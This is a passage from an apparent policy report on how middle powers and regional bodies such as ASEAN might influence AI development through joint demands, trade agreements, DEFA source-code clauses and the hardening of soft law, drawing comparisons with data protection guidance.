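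An offer of $20 million would be less effective, because a government whose departure would defeat the demand gains $25 million by staying. A coalition that needs every member is therefore better protected against small offers, although a single angry minister could end it.

Joint demands about development are harder to sustain than joint demands about deployment, because a repair to the main model reaches everyone, including citizens of the countries that dropped the demand. If the developer had instead supplied a filter worth $30 million only to the countries that kept the demand, a government that took the $20 million would have lost the filter and ended up $5 million worse off than if it had kept the demand too.

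Policy advisers already encourage governments to make such deals. Chatham House recommends formal partnerships in which countries trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power, and says that deliberate alignment with the United States or China is the most coherent path for many middle powers. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* urges the British government to build leverage to secure access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. This advice is sensible for a single country, but following it uses up leverage that a joint demand for testing would need.

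Alliances create similar incentives. Brookings describes joining an American framework as the default for middle powers that have none of their own, and notes that the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 after French opposition. According to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026), Britain announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in September while campaigning for global AI rules that President Trump rejects. The British government may manage both, but it could lose the partnership if the campaign annoys Washington. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

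But a government that breaks with the group can't always rely on the reward. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Mythos within weeks of Anthropic offering it to fifteen partner countries. A government that had dropped a safety demand in return for that access would have ended up without the access as well.

### The US-Malaysia trade agreement

Trade concessions are the easiest of these rewards to document. On 26 October 2025 Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) in Kuala Lumpur. ASEAN's leaders, meeting there the same day, adopted the AI Safety Network that Malaysia had proposed.

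Malaysia was negotiating under the threat of higher tariffs. According to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, the agreement set a 19% tariff on most Malaysian goods and removed it for 1,711 product categories, which made up about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States. In return, Malaysia made several promises about digital policy:

- It would not impose digital services taxes that discriminate against US companies "in law or in fact".
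- It would refrain from measures that discriminate against US digital services, although a footnote preserves its right to regulate in the public interest.
- It would consult the United States before making a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".
- It would not require US companies to hand over or give access to technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business.

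The main text doesn't mention AI, but these promises could affect an AI rule. Malaysia could probably require every developer to test its models in Malay, since the rule would apply equally to American, Chinese and Malaysian companies. The United States might still complain if the rule covered only the most powerful models, most of which are American. The tax clause prohibits discrimination "in law or in fact", but the digital services clause leaves out those words, so the two governments could argue over whether it covers a rule that is neutral on paper but mainly affects American companies.

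A rule that gave independent evaluators routine access to a model before release would be riskier, because a developer could call the model proprietary technology. But the agreement lets a regulator obtain source code or an algorithm for a specific investigation or inspection. It also exempts government procurement from the clause, so Malaysia could require routine access more safely in its own contracts than in a law covering every company.

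The duty to consult is weaker than it sounds. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said it did not require American approval, as Malay Mail's *Not mandatory, just consultation* (2025) reported. A separate clause is more threatening because it lets the United States end the deal and restore the original tariff if Malaysia makes a new bilateral free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential US interests, and consultations fail. A nonbinding ASEAN guide almost certainly isn't an agreement of either kind. Soft law therefore gives the United States less to retaliate against, an advantage its supporters seldom mention.

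Malaysia also gave up a possible bargaining tool. *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, a fact sheet from the US trade representative's office, lists a Malaysian commitment not to ban or limit exports of critical minerals and rare earths to the United States. Malaysia would have had to break that commitment to join other countries in withholding minerals.

The agreement never took effect because Malaysia did not ratify it. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* describes a substantial domestic backlash and says that even Tengku Zafrul acknowledged the deal was lopsided. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void" on 16 March, but seemed to retreat the next day.

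A US official then said that Malaysia had not told Washington of any withdrawal, according to The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026). RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) adds that neither government had issued a formal notice ending the deal. In spring 2026, the digital clauses were not in force, but the two governments had not clearly abandoned them. According to Fulcrum, the clauses could survive in a revised deal because they never depended on the emergency powers law.

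The United States also has other ways to apply pressure. After the ruling it imposed a temporary 10% tariff on imports from around the world. In March it opened two trade investigations that could lead to new tariffs on Malaysia, one into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies and the other into forced labour in 60. Neither is about digital rules, but a trade minister facing both has good reason to avoid adding a dispute over AI.

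Malaysia's experience may still make other governments wary of such bargains. The agreement expressly allowed the United States to impose additional tariffs for reasons such as national security, so Malaysia could have kept all its digital promises and still lost the benefit. The domestic backlash also shows that giving way to the United States can hurt a government politically.

### Leicht's case against trying, and the replies

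Some AI policy writers think middle powers shouldn't try to influence American development at all. In the essay by Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the target is the AI safety movement, meaning the funders, researchers and campaigners who work on catastrophic risks from AI. His argument has five main premises:

1. The US government will not let other countries decide how American companies develop AI.
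2. Developers can use the US government's support and their own economic weight to escape any foreign rule that becomes a burden.
3. Foreign regulation worked best when few politicians were paying attention, and they are paying attention now.
4. Trying anyway provokes a backlash, both in the United States and in the middle powers.
5. The movement's money, staff and credibility are limited, and it would do more good by helping middle powers with deployment, such as by building defences against misuse.

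The first four are empirical, although partly predictions. The fifth also depends on a judgement about which risks matter most.

**American resistance.** Trump's rejection of global rules and the terms his government sought from Malaysia both support Leicht's view of the US government. The British plan for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, will be a further test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI"), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, reports that Britain will first seek consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, starting from four general principles covering transparency, risk management and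 human control.

The G20 member that wants the weakest demands may well be the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. It largely accepts Leicht's premise but proposes persuasion instead of pressure. If the US government agreed to even modest demands, it could enforce them on US companies, which ASEAN cannot do.

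Governments can also address a request directly to developers. OpenAI, for example, could add a test in Khmer without any concession from the US government. Washington's position would matter only if it objected to the test or OpenAI asked for its help.

Leicht's main example of how developers can escape foreign rules is the EU. He calls the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter a very effective tool for implementing the AI Act, but doubts that the EU will enforce anything truly burdensome. He also questions how much the EU's rules add to SB-53, a California law that requires frontier developers to be transparent about safety. Leicht wrote this before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so the investigations it is reportedly planning will provide better evidence. If the Commission makes Anthropic or OpenAI change how it contains models during testing, despite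 American objections, his premise will look much weaker. If it drops the cases after a tariff threat, he will have been right. The outcome will be weaker evidence about voluntary guides, which developers can ignore without the US government's help.

Leicht argues that the EU's data protection law succeeded partly because officials built up its compliance procedures before opposition grew. He says this kind of regulation works best when mid-level technical officials negotiate it out of public view, which is largely how ASEAN's digital officials work. His argument therefore counts more against public campaigns for a global treaty than against a low-profile request for another language test. He would probably reply that no AI issue stays low-profile for long, and the attention that AI now gets from presidents and prime ministers supports him.

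The premise that foreign rules cause a backlash against American safety bills has the least evidence. Leicht reports that American safety advocates often have to deny wanting to import European ideas of governance, but he doesn't point to a vote they lost or a poll that moved against them for this reason. One could test the premise by checking whether opposition to American safety bills grew after foreign rules took effect, and whether opponents cited those rules.

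Leicht's most dramatic example is a paper by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, which proposes that middle powers act jointly to stop the most dangerous development. He says their leverage would include threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He praises the paper's honesty about what it would take to change development from outside, but says the strategy has "no off-ramps" and greatly rewards defection. He predicts that it would offend both Americans and the governments it is meant to recruit, but concedes that this perception hasn't yet spread.

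Leicht seems right about defection, since a developer or government facing a complete halt would offer far more than $50 million to break up the coalition. But this doesn't show that smaller joint demands would fail, because nobody would pay much to avoid an extra round of tests. Conjecture and ControlAI might answer that extra tests won't prevent a catastrophe and only a halt would. Their main disagreement with Leicht would then be about whether a halt is achievable.

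The Astralis Foundation thinks influence over AI development is still worth pursuing. Its 2026 funding call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work that includes building leverage, using it to make AI safer and helping the great powers coordinate. The foundation argues that middle powers can contribute through chip supply chains and data centres, and as independent evaluators or neutral parties that verify agreements. It cites as past successes the EU's AI Act, Britain's AI Safety Institute and the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that brought together American and Chinese scientists. The Singapore Consensus comes closest to regional soft law, but agreeing on research priorities falls far short of changing how a company trains a model.

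Leicht is one of the call's advisers, so the two sides may be closer than his essay suggests, though he doesn't necessarily endorse every project on its list. In the essay, he allows that middle powers might one day influence development if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests. In an interview recorded in June 2026, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he set out strategies from pragmatic to radical and admitted that several probably wouldn't happen.

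Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. If that is right, governments may be more willing to share the losses that come with a demand than Leicht assumes. This will become clearer when one of them has to turn down a data centre or a trade concession to maintain a demand.

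The political risk of making a demand also varies widely. A ministry that asks for a safety test in Khmer loses little goodwill in Washington and can still spend most of its time preparing hospitals and banks for AI-assisted attacks. A ministry that threatens to withhold chip-making equipment may be able to make that threat only once.

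## How regional guidance turns into national law and trade rules

A developer can ignore an ASEAN guide without legal consequences, but would find it harder to ignore a Vietnamese statute or a contract with a Thai bank that repeats the guide's wording. Hardening, the passage of soft law into binding rules, could therefore give a regional text's provisions legal force. It also avoids the need for consensus, since one government can turn "consider testing" into "test" in its own law without the agreement of the other ten ASEAN members.

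### Four routes

The most direct route is for a parliament to copy a recommendation into a statute, replace "should" with "must", and add a regulator and a fine. The statute then binds companies wherever that country has jurisdiction.

Courts can also give a nonbinding text legal weight without any new law. Suppose a hospital in Manila uses a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose in Tagalog, and the patient sues for negligence. The court must decide whether the hospital took reasonable care. The patient's lawyer points out that the hospital never tested the chatbot, although ASEAN's guide advises deployers to test their systems. The judge doesn't have to follow the guide, but may treat it as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done. A regulator investigating the hospital could use the guide the same way. If the hospital loses, it may try to recover the money from the developer,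 and it will probably ask for Tagalog test results before it buys another chatbot.

Regional guidance can become legally binding without a lawsuit or new legislation when a buyer copies it into a contract and the supplier signs. Indonesia already uses public purchasing to set conditions on software suppliers, though not because of any regional AI text. Under a 2019 regulation, suppliers of custom software to public bodies must hand over the source code or deposit it with a third party, according to *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a brief from a research institute that advises ASEAN.

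Governments can also write guidance into a treaty, where the choice of verb determines how far it binds them. If members "shall apply" a guide, its recommendations become obligations between states. If they "shall take it into account", an official can read the guide, reject it and still comply. Either way, a developer has no duty until a member passes its own law.

Binding law sometimes comes first. *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, by Tan, Chan and Foo, explains that ASEAN often starts with a treaty and then fills in the details with nonbinding work plans, as it did after its 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. On sensitive subjects such as human rights, it has tended to start with a declaration and follow it with more soft law. ASEAN's AI guides have so far followed this second pattern.

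### How to tell where a law came from

A national law can resemble a regional guide without having been influenced by it. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics all include transparency provisions, as does almost every other AI law or guideline. Legislators who require transparency could have taken the idea from any of these, or could have been responding to a domestic scandal.

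Similar wording is good evidence only if the wording is unusual. Say that a new law came either from ASEAN's guide or from the EU's Act, and that the two looked equally likely before anyone read it. A law based on the guide would include a transparency duty 95% of the time, and a law based on the Act 90% of the time. Finding such a duty raises the probability that the guide was the source from 50% to only about 51%. Now suppose the guide had recommended safety tests in Indonesian, Thai and Khmer. A law based on the guide might copy this half the time, while a law based on the Act would include the same three languages perhaps 1% of the time. Finding them would raise the probability to 98%. (All these percentages are invented.)

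ASEAN's actual guide has few details this distinctive, so its influence would be hard to detect even if it were real.

Dates can rule out a regional guide as the source of a bill if the bill was written first. Drafting records can show which texts officials consulted and which sentences they copied. Comparing members with similar countries outside the bloc also helps. If Malaysia and Thailand adopt a rule soon after ASEAN recommends it, but Sri Lanka and Bangladesh adopt it at the same time, the cause is probably something all four have in common.

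Regional guidance can influence whether a country passes an AI law without influencing what the law requires. For example, it might persuade a hesitant minister that AI needs a law. If the ministry's lawyers then copied the duties from EU law, developers would be following European ideas.

### Vietnam, Malaysia, Kenya and Brazil

Vietnam went furthest in Southeast Asia. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, effective 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels and covers foreign organisations active in Vietnam. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems need a contact point in the country, and some systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against set requirements, before use. The law leaves the size of fines to later government rules. Its heaviest duties depend on how a system is used, so they affect developers of general-purpose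 models mainly when someone builds those models into high-risk products.

The legal risk classes and conformity assessments in Vietnam's law resemble those central to the EU's AI Act, while ASEAN's guide only advises organisations to assess their own risks. The contact point is similar to the domestic representative that South Korea requires of large foreign AI companies. ASEAN's guide may have helped make AI regulation seem normal in Vietnam, but the parts of the law that a foreign company could breach have more obvious sources in the EU and South Korea.

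Malaysia's government announced an AI governance bill for 2026. Until parliament passes it, the bill places no duties on foreign developers and carries no penalties. Malaysia also has voluntary AI guidelines, published seven months after the ASEAN guide. It took their seven principles from its national roadmap for 2021 to 2025. Several match the seven in the ASEAN guide, but the roadmap is older than that guide, so the similarity is not evidence of ASEAN's influence.

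Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, eight months after the African Union called on its members to write one. The timing is consistent with African Union influence, although many governments were writing AI strategies by then. The strategy is also soft law. It sets out the government's plans, and a foreign developer can't be fined under it.

Brazil's bill would matter most to a frontier developer. The version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 and sent to the lower house has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" would have to test them, document the results and reduce the risks before release. Like the EU's duties on such models, these requirements could well affect how the models are developed. Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil.

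The OAS deserves little credit for it. The region's ministers adopted their declaration on safe and trustworthy AI on 13 December, three days after the Senate voted, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term for the most capable models. Officials may have exchanged ideas earlier, while working on the OAS framework, but that text is mostly about governments' own data and AI.

### The banks' common baseline

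Banks could make guidance binding by writing it into their contracts. On 13 and 14 November 2026, Southeast Asia's banking associations met in Manila and agreed to continue work on an ASEAN-wide baseline for AI governance in banking (Magsaysay, 2026, *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework*). They want to reduce the regulatory differences that make it hard to use the same AI system in several countries. The baseline will be practical, principles-based guidance that each market can adopt at its own pace. The associations still have to write a roadmap of priorities and responsibilities.

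The baseline would therefore also be soft law, and it is still a plan. Its advantage over a ministers' declaration is that its backers represent paying customers. A bank that adopts the baseline can write it into its next contract with a developer, and a central bank could later ask other banks why they had not done the same.

In a hypothetical case, two hundred banks each spend $500,000 a year on one developer's model, which brings the developer $100 million in revenue and $40 million in profit. If one bank asks for safety tests in Thai, Khmer and four other languages, the developer refuses, because the tests cost $3 million and the bank accounts for only $200,000 of that profit. If all two hundred put the same request in their contracts and would switch suppliers over it, the developer runs the tests. It still wouldn't spend $60 million retraining its main model just to keep these customers.

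The banks' shared wording matters as much as their combined spending. Two hundred different questionnaires would take far more work to answer than one, and the developer could reasonably say that no two banks wanted the same thing.

But the banks have their own priorities. Magsaysay describes an effort to make AI easier to deploy across borders, share more information about AI-driven cyberattacks, and hold two workshops a year on scams instead of one. A baseline written for these purposes will probably cover how a bank approves a credit model, protects customers' data and handles complaints. It is less likely to cover whether the underlying model helps someone who asks in Khmer how to make a poison, because that isn't a banking risk.

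### A binding agreement by consensus

ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the bloc's first standalone binding agreement on the digital economy, with rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It also bans import duties on cross-border digital transmissions, according to Wired-GOV. The agreement suggests that consensus among eleven governments with very different economies can produce binding rules as well as nonbinding texts.

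This is partly because the members don't all have to do the same things at the same time. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries that are ready can go ahead with particular projects and let others join later, so that ASEAN can progress "not at the slowest member". For example, a group of governments could allow data to flow freely in one sector, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. In the earlier hazard guide example, this would resemble letting each government opt out of individual tests.

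The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* reports that negotiators had largely finished the provisions on AI and other emerging technologies by October 2025. Data flows, privacy, digital identity and payments took longer, and the talks ended only in May 2026. According to the foundation, the early chapters were less sensitive, so members could agree on broad principles and cooperation, whereas the later ones involved existing national laws.

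This fits the argument that consensus produces shallow agreements, since the governments settled AI easily by asking little of one another. A more generous reading is that negotiators could build on principles everyone had already accepted in ASEAN's AI guides. Both may be true, because those principles were easy to accept.

#### The AI provisions

蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) ("Eleven ASEAN countries sign the digital economy framework agreement DEFA, text not yet published") found no public text of the agreement on 15 November, the day after the signing, although Singapore's trade ministry had said the text would come out when the ministers signed. This section therefore relies on descriptions of the AI provisions, and the exact verbs in the text could change its account of them.

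Those descriptions mostly agree. AI falls under a pillar called "Cooperation on Emerging Technologies", which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says is meant to complement the two ASEAN guides and the roadmap. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), written for Japanese companies in November 2025, JETRO expected the pillar to provide for cooperation and sharing good practice without binding obligations, since most members had no AI law to align. After the signing, Nuval's *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (2026) summarised the plan as using AI and similar technologies for innovation and preparing economies for what comes next.

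If this is accurate, the agreement is binding as a whole, but its AI provisions require governments only to attend meetings and share their experience. Nothing in these accounts suggests that governments must make developers test their models, and a treaty that "complements" a guide doesn't turn the guide's recommendations into law.

The agreement could still lead to something stronger. Tan and colleagues, lawyers at the National University of Singapore, wrote during the talks that they expected members to add detail later through binding protocols or nonbinding work plans. A protocol could include a request like the Khmer test. Members would need to agree on it, but the framework would already exist, and willing members might be able to start without the rest.

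#### Disputes

Tan and colleagues expected the agreement to include dispute settlement, as ASEAN's binding treaties generally do. They also noted in April 2024 that members had never used ASEAN's own dispute procedures against one another, because they value friendly relations. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada likewise thinks members will rely more on coordination and phased implementation than on formal disputes.

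Whether DEFA's AI provisions are subject to dispute settlement depends on the agreement's wording, which the descriptions don't make clear. Digital trade agreements often exclude dispute settlement, and some allow it only for selected provisions (World Economic Forum, 2025). The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Singapore, Chile, New Zealand and South Korea limits it to subjects such as non-discrimination, customs duties and data flows. If DEFA follows that model, disputes over its AI provisions could not go to dispute settlement.

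Even if a ruling were possible, it would be of limited help. Thailand could use the treaty to bring a case against Vietnam, but neither country could use it to bring one against a company such as OpenAI. A trade dispute about AI would also be much more likely to challenge a rule for being too strict than to challenge a government for cooperating too little on AI safety. For example, a government whose companies had trouble with Vietnam's conformity assessments could call them a trade barrier.

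#### Entry into force

The agreement will take effect on 13 May 2027, 180 days after the signing, and will replace the 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, according to a statement from Singapore's trade ministry that Cepeda cites. Members must also complete their own procedures. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would need to ratify the agreement, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected ratifications within the 180 days. Such treaties are often delayed when a parliament is slow. Timor-Leste took part in the signing, but Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026) reports that it still has to complete its accession.

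### Source code clauses

DEFA may affect AI developers more through what it prevents governments from doing. Radar Digital lists source code protection among the subjects DEFA covers. Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write, and companies usually guard it as a trade secret.

A typical clause bars a government from requiring a foreign company to transfer or give access to its source code as a condition for selling the software in the country. It usually covers mass-market software and exempts software for critical infrastructure or software custom-made for a government. It is meant to stop governments from forcing companies to give their technology to local rivals. The African Union's Peace and Security Council favours industrial policies that include "disclosure of source code", which would conflict with such a clause if the council's members signed one.

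Companies try to influence these texts too. In March 2025, the EU-ASEAN Business Council's *DEFA Draft Text Suggestions* offered negotiators a long list of proposed wording, including a rule that members should not use data localisation (a requirement to keep data inside the country) as a cybersecurity tool.

#### The argument about inspection

Critics worry that the clauses protect companies from regulators as well as from rivals. Mahusin and Prilliadi explain that a regulator might need to look at code to find discrimination in automated decisions, unlawful use of data, anti-competitive conduct or a safety fault. Sometimes it needs to do this before a product goes on sale, as with software in a medical device, and sometimes while investigating harm that has already happened. A flat ban on demanding access would block both kinds of inspection.

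Newer agreements answer this with exceptions, and they differ in how much they allow:

| Agreement | Access the clause expressly allows | Does it also protect algorithms? |
|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) | None, though a government may require changes to the code so that it complies with the law | No |
| UK–Singapore | Investigations, enforcement and court proceedings | Yes |
| South Korea–Singapore | Investigations, enforcement and court proceedings | Yes |
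| EU–Singapore | The same, plus checks before a product is sold | No |

Under the oldest of these, the CPTPP, a government may order a company to fix its code but has no express right to inspect the code to see whether it needs fixing. The later exceptions for investigations close most of that gap, but an investigation usually starts from a suspicion, and a regulator may have trouble forming one about software it has never seen. Only the EU–Singapore agreement clearly allows a routine check before release, when it could still affect development.

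Mahusin and Prilliadi recommended that DEFA keep the basic ban but expressly allow access before and after release, with safeguards against leaks, and that it settle how the ban applies to algorithms and government purchasing. They distinguish access from disclosure. An inspector can read code on a secure computer in the company's office without copying or publishing it. Malaysia already applies a similar principle in criminal cases, where investigators with a magistrate's warrant can compel access. The final wording will show whether DEFA's negotiators took this advice. JETRO expected national security exceptions that governments could invoke without dispute, which would give members considerable discretion and companies less protection than they wanted.

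Some governments have avoided the problem by leaving the clause out. The partnership agreement between Singapore, Chile, New Zealand and South Korea has no binding rule on source code, and neither does the draft agreement on electronic commerce negotiated at the World Trade Organization. The United States withdrew its proposal for such a rule from those negotiations but obtained one from Malaysia in their October 2025 trade agreement.

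#### How much this matters for frontier models

The kind of testing discussed so far depends less on source code than critics of the clauses might suggest. An evaluator can check whether a model will explain in Khmer how to make a poison by asking it in Khmer. This requires access to the model, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, but not to its source code. A trained model's numerical values also fit poorly under a definition of source code as readable instructions, because they weren't written by a programmer and can't simply be read.

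A developer could still argue that its model is an algorithm "expressed in" source code, and the agreements that protect algorithms give that argument some basis. The clauses would matter more if a regulator wanted to inspect the programs used in training, for instance to check whether the company had removed dangerous chemistry from the data. A government that foresees such inspections should negotiate an exception for pre-release checks before it signs the treaty, since later changes would require the other members to agree.

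## What regional data protection guidance achieved

Governments have issued nonbinding guidance on personal data since 1980, so data protection offers the longest record for judging what the regional AI texts might achieve. The field covers how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Bygrave's *Transatlantic Tensions on Data Privacy* explains that Europeans usually call it data protection, while Americans and others more often call it privacy. By March 2025, 172 countries had data protection laws, some of which openly drew on nonbinding texts. It is much harder to show that companies then treated people's data differently.

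### The OECD Guidelines

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, adopted its Privacy Guidelines in September 1980 as a recommendation to member governments. Under the guidelines' eight principles, an organisation should limit what data it collects, keep the data accurate, state its purpose, and use the data only for that purpose unless the person agrees or the law allows otherwise. It should also protect the data, be open about its practices, let people see and correct the data it holds about them, and be accountable for following the other principles.

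The drafters could draw on existing national laws. *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (Greenleaf, 2025) dates the first to Sweden in 1973, and several other European countries had followed by 1980. But the Guidelines spread the principles to countries that had no such law. In some cases the legislators named the Guidelines as their source, which is far better evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the OECD recommendation and records that Australia had agreed to take part in it. The stated aim of New Zealand's 1993 Act was to protect privacy "in general accordance with" the Guidelines.

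In Canada, companies, consumer groups and officials used the OECD principles to write a voluntary privacy code, which the Canadian Standards Association published in 1996. Four years later, Parliament attached the code to a new statute for private companies, making its firmer provisions legally binding. Parliament kept the word "should" wherever the code had used it, and added a clause explaining that the word marks a recommendation, not an obligation.

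The OECD Guidelines therefore influenced what companies had to do, but slowly. Australia's 1988 Act mainly covered federal agencies, and most of the country's private sector came under the law only in 2001, twenty-one years after the Guidelines. With a similar delay, an AI guide would come too late to affect any model that existed when ministers signed it.

### Certificates from APEC

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies, including the United States and China. In 2004 its ministers endorsed a nonbinding Privacy Framework that largely follows the OECD principles. In 2011 APEC added the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme that companies could join directly.

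A company that wants a certificate fills in a questionnaire about its own practices. An outside body approved by the scheme, called an "accountability agent", compares the answers with 50 requirements and tells the company what to fix. The company then receives a certificate, which it must renew every year. An economy must show that it has a regulator able to enforce its companies' promises before those companies can take part.

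That last step gives a voluntary scheme some legal force. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Vipvape, a maker of handheld vaporisers, for claiming on its website that it took part in the scheme when it had no certificate. Vipvape did not have to join, but once it told customers that it had, the law against deceiving consumers applied. A regional AI body could use the same law by asking developers to state publicly which tests they had run, although a developer could avoid the legal risk by stating nothing.

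Few companies joined APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, because certification saved most companies very little work. Nine economies took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, Australia and the Philippines. IBM became the first certified company in 2013, but by 2021 only a few dozen companies held certificates, most of them American. Japan and Singapore accept a certificate as a basis for sending personal data abroad, but the EU doesn't, and a certified company still has to obey each country's own law.

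The companies that joined were probably those already close to meeting the 50 requirements. Some may have fixed a gap or two that the agent pointed out. Measuring the scheme's effect would require the agents' lists of corrections, which outsiders don't normally see.

In 2022 the United States and six other participants set up a separate Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum so that economies outside the Asia-Pacific could join. The United Kingdom became an associate the following year, and the forum began issuing its own certificates in 2025. APEC works by consensus, so the separate forum also prevents China and Russia, which are APEC members, from blocking the scheme. A few willing governments can likewise move a weak regional agreement on AI into a separate forum, though they can then no longer claim to speak for the whole region.

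### The other regional texts

| Text | Year | Who adopted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAS privacy principles | 2012, updated 2021 | The OAS's legal committee; the General Assembly approved the update | Nonbinding |
| Malabo Convention | 2014, in force 2023 | African Union heads of state | Binds states that ratify it |
| ASEAN Framework on Personal Data Protection | 2016 | Telecommunications and IT ministers | Nonbinding |
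| Ibero-American data protection standards | 2017 | Data protection authorities of Latin America, Spain and Portugal | Nonbinding |
| ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses | 2021 | Digital ministers | Voluntary, but enforceable between companies that sign them |

ASEAN's 2016 framework came too late to explain the region's first privacy laws, which Malaysia passed in 2010 and Singapore and the Philippines in 2012. Thailand passed its law in 2019, after the framework, but that law includes a right to move one's data to another company and a duty to report data breaches, neither of which is in the framework. *The European model*, from the French data protection regulator CNIL, reports that the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf traced both features to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

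ASEAN's 2021 model clauses give companies ready-made privacy terms for sending personal data abroad. A Thai retailer that wants to store customer records in a Vietnamese data centre can copy the clauses into its contract instead of paying lawyers to draft terms. The clauses are voluntary, but they become binding once the contract is signed, so the retailer can sue if the data centre leaks the records. Because contracts are private, it is hard to know how many companies use the clauses or what they would have signed otherwise. The clauses also save work for both sides, whereas a request to retrain an AI model would not.

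The nonbinding Ibero-American standards largely passed European rules on to Latin America. The data protection authorities adopted the standards in June 2017, a little over a year after the EU adopted the GDPR, and the standards share many of its features, including the right to move one's data. Legislators could therefore borrow European law from a Spanish or Portuguese text that regulators in their own region had approved. The OAS principles had less chance to influence legislators. Argentina passed a law in 2000 and Mexico in 2010, before the first version of the principles, and Brazil passed its law in 2018, before they were updated.

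The African Union chose a treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which its leaders adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. It requires each party to pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority. The convention needed ratification by only fifteen of the union's 55 member states, but it took almost nine years to enter into force, on 8 June 2023.

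Many African governments passed data protection laws before the convention took effect. South Africa did so in 2013 and Kenya in 2019, and Nigeria's president signed its Data Protection Act four days after the convention took effect. None of the three was among the fifteen states that had ratified it. Nigeria also belonged to the Economic Community of West African States, which adopted a binding data protection act in 2010, but it took nine years to issue even a national regulation. Binding regional agreements evidently did little to speed up the national laws that companies must follow.

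### Greenleaf's counts and who deserves the credit

For many years, Greenleaf has counted the countries with privacy laws that meet minimum international standards. Greenleaf (2017), in *Global Tables of Data Privacy Laws and Bills (5th Ed 2017)*, gives totals of 76 countries in 2011, 109 in 2015 and 120 in 2017. The total reached 132 in 2019 and 172 in March 2025. On average, 3.3 countries a year have joined the list since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, use a professional association's directory of comprehensive laws and count 28 fewer countries than Greenleaf's 2025 total. By either count, most countries now have such a law.

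To find out where the laws came from, Greenleaf compared two European standards with two from elsewhere, according to the paper's abstract (reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2012). The European standards are the EU's 1995 directive and Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The others are the OECD Guidelines and the APEC Framework. Greenleaf treated the ten main features that set the European standards apart as signs of European influence. They include an independent data protection authority, limits on sending data to countries with weak protection, extra safeguards for sensitive data and a right to have data deleted.

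Countries writing privacy laws heavily favoured the European model. According to CNIL, Greenleaf noted in 2012 that laws passed after the EU directive were highly similar to it. China's 2021 privacy law has a data transfer clause that closely resembles the EU's, and Privacy Laws & Business observed in 2019 that countries revising their laws had invariably strengthened them in ways that reflected parts of the GDPR. *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) argues that such revisions now matter more than first-time laws, and counts only 12 countries that passed their first law in 2023 and 2024.

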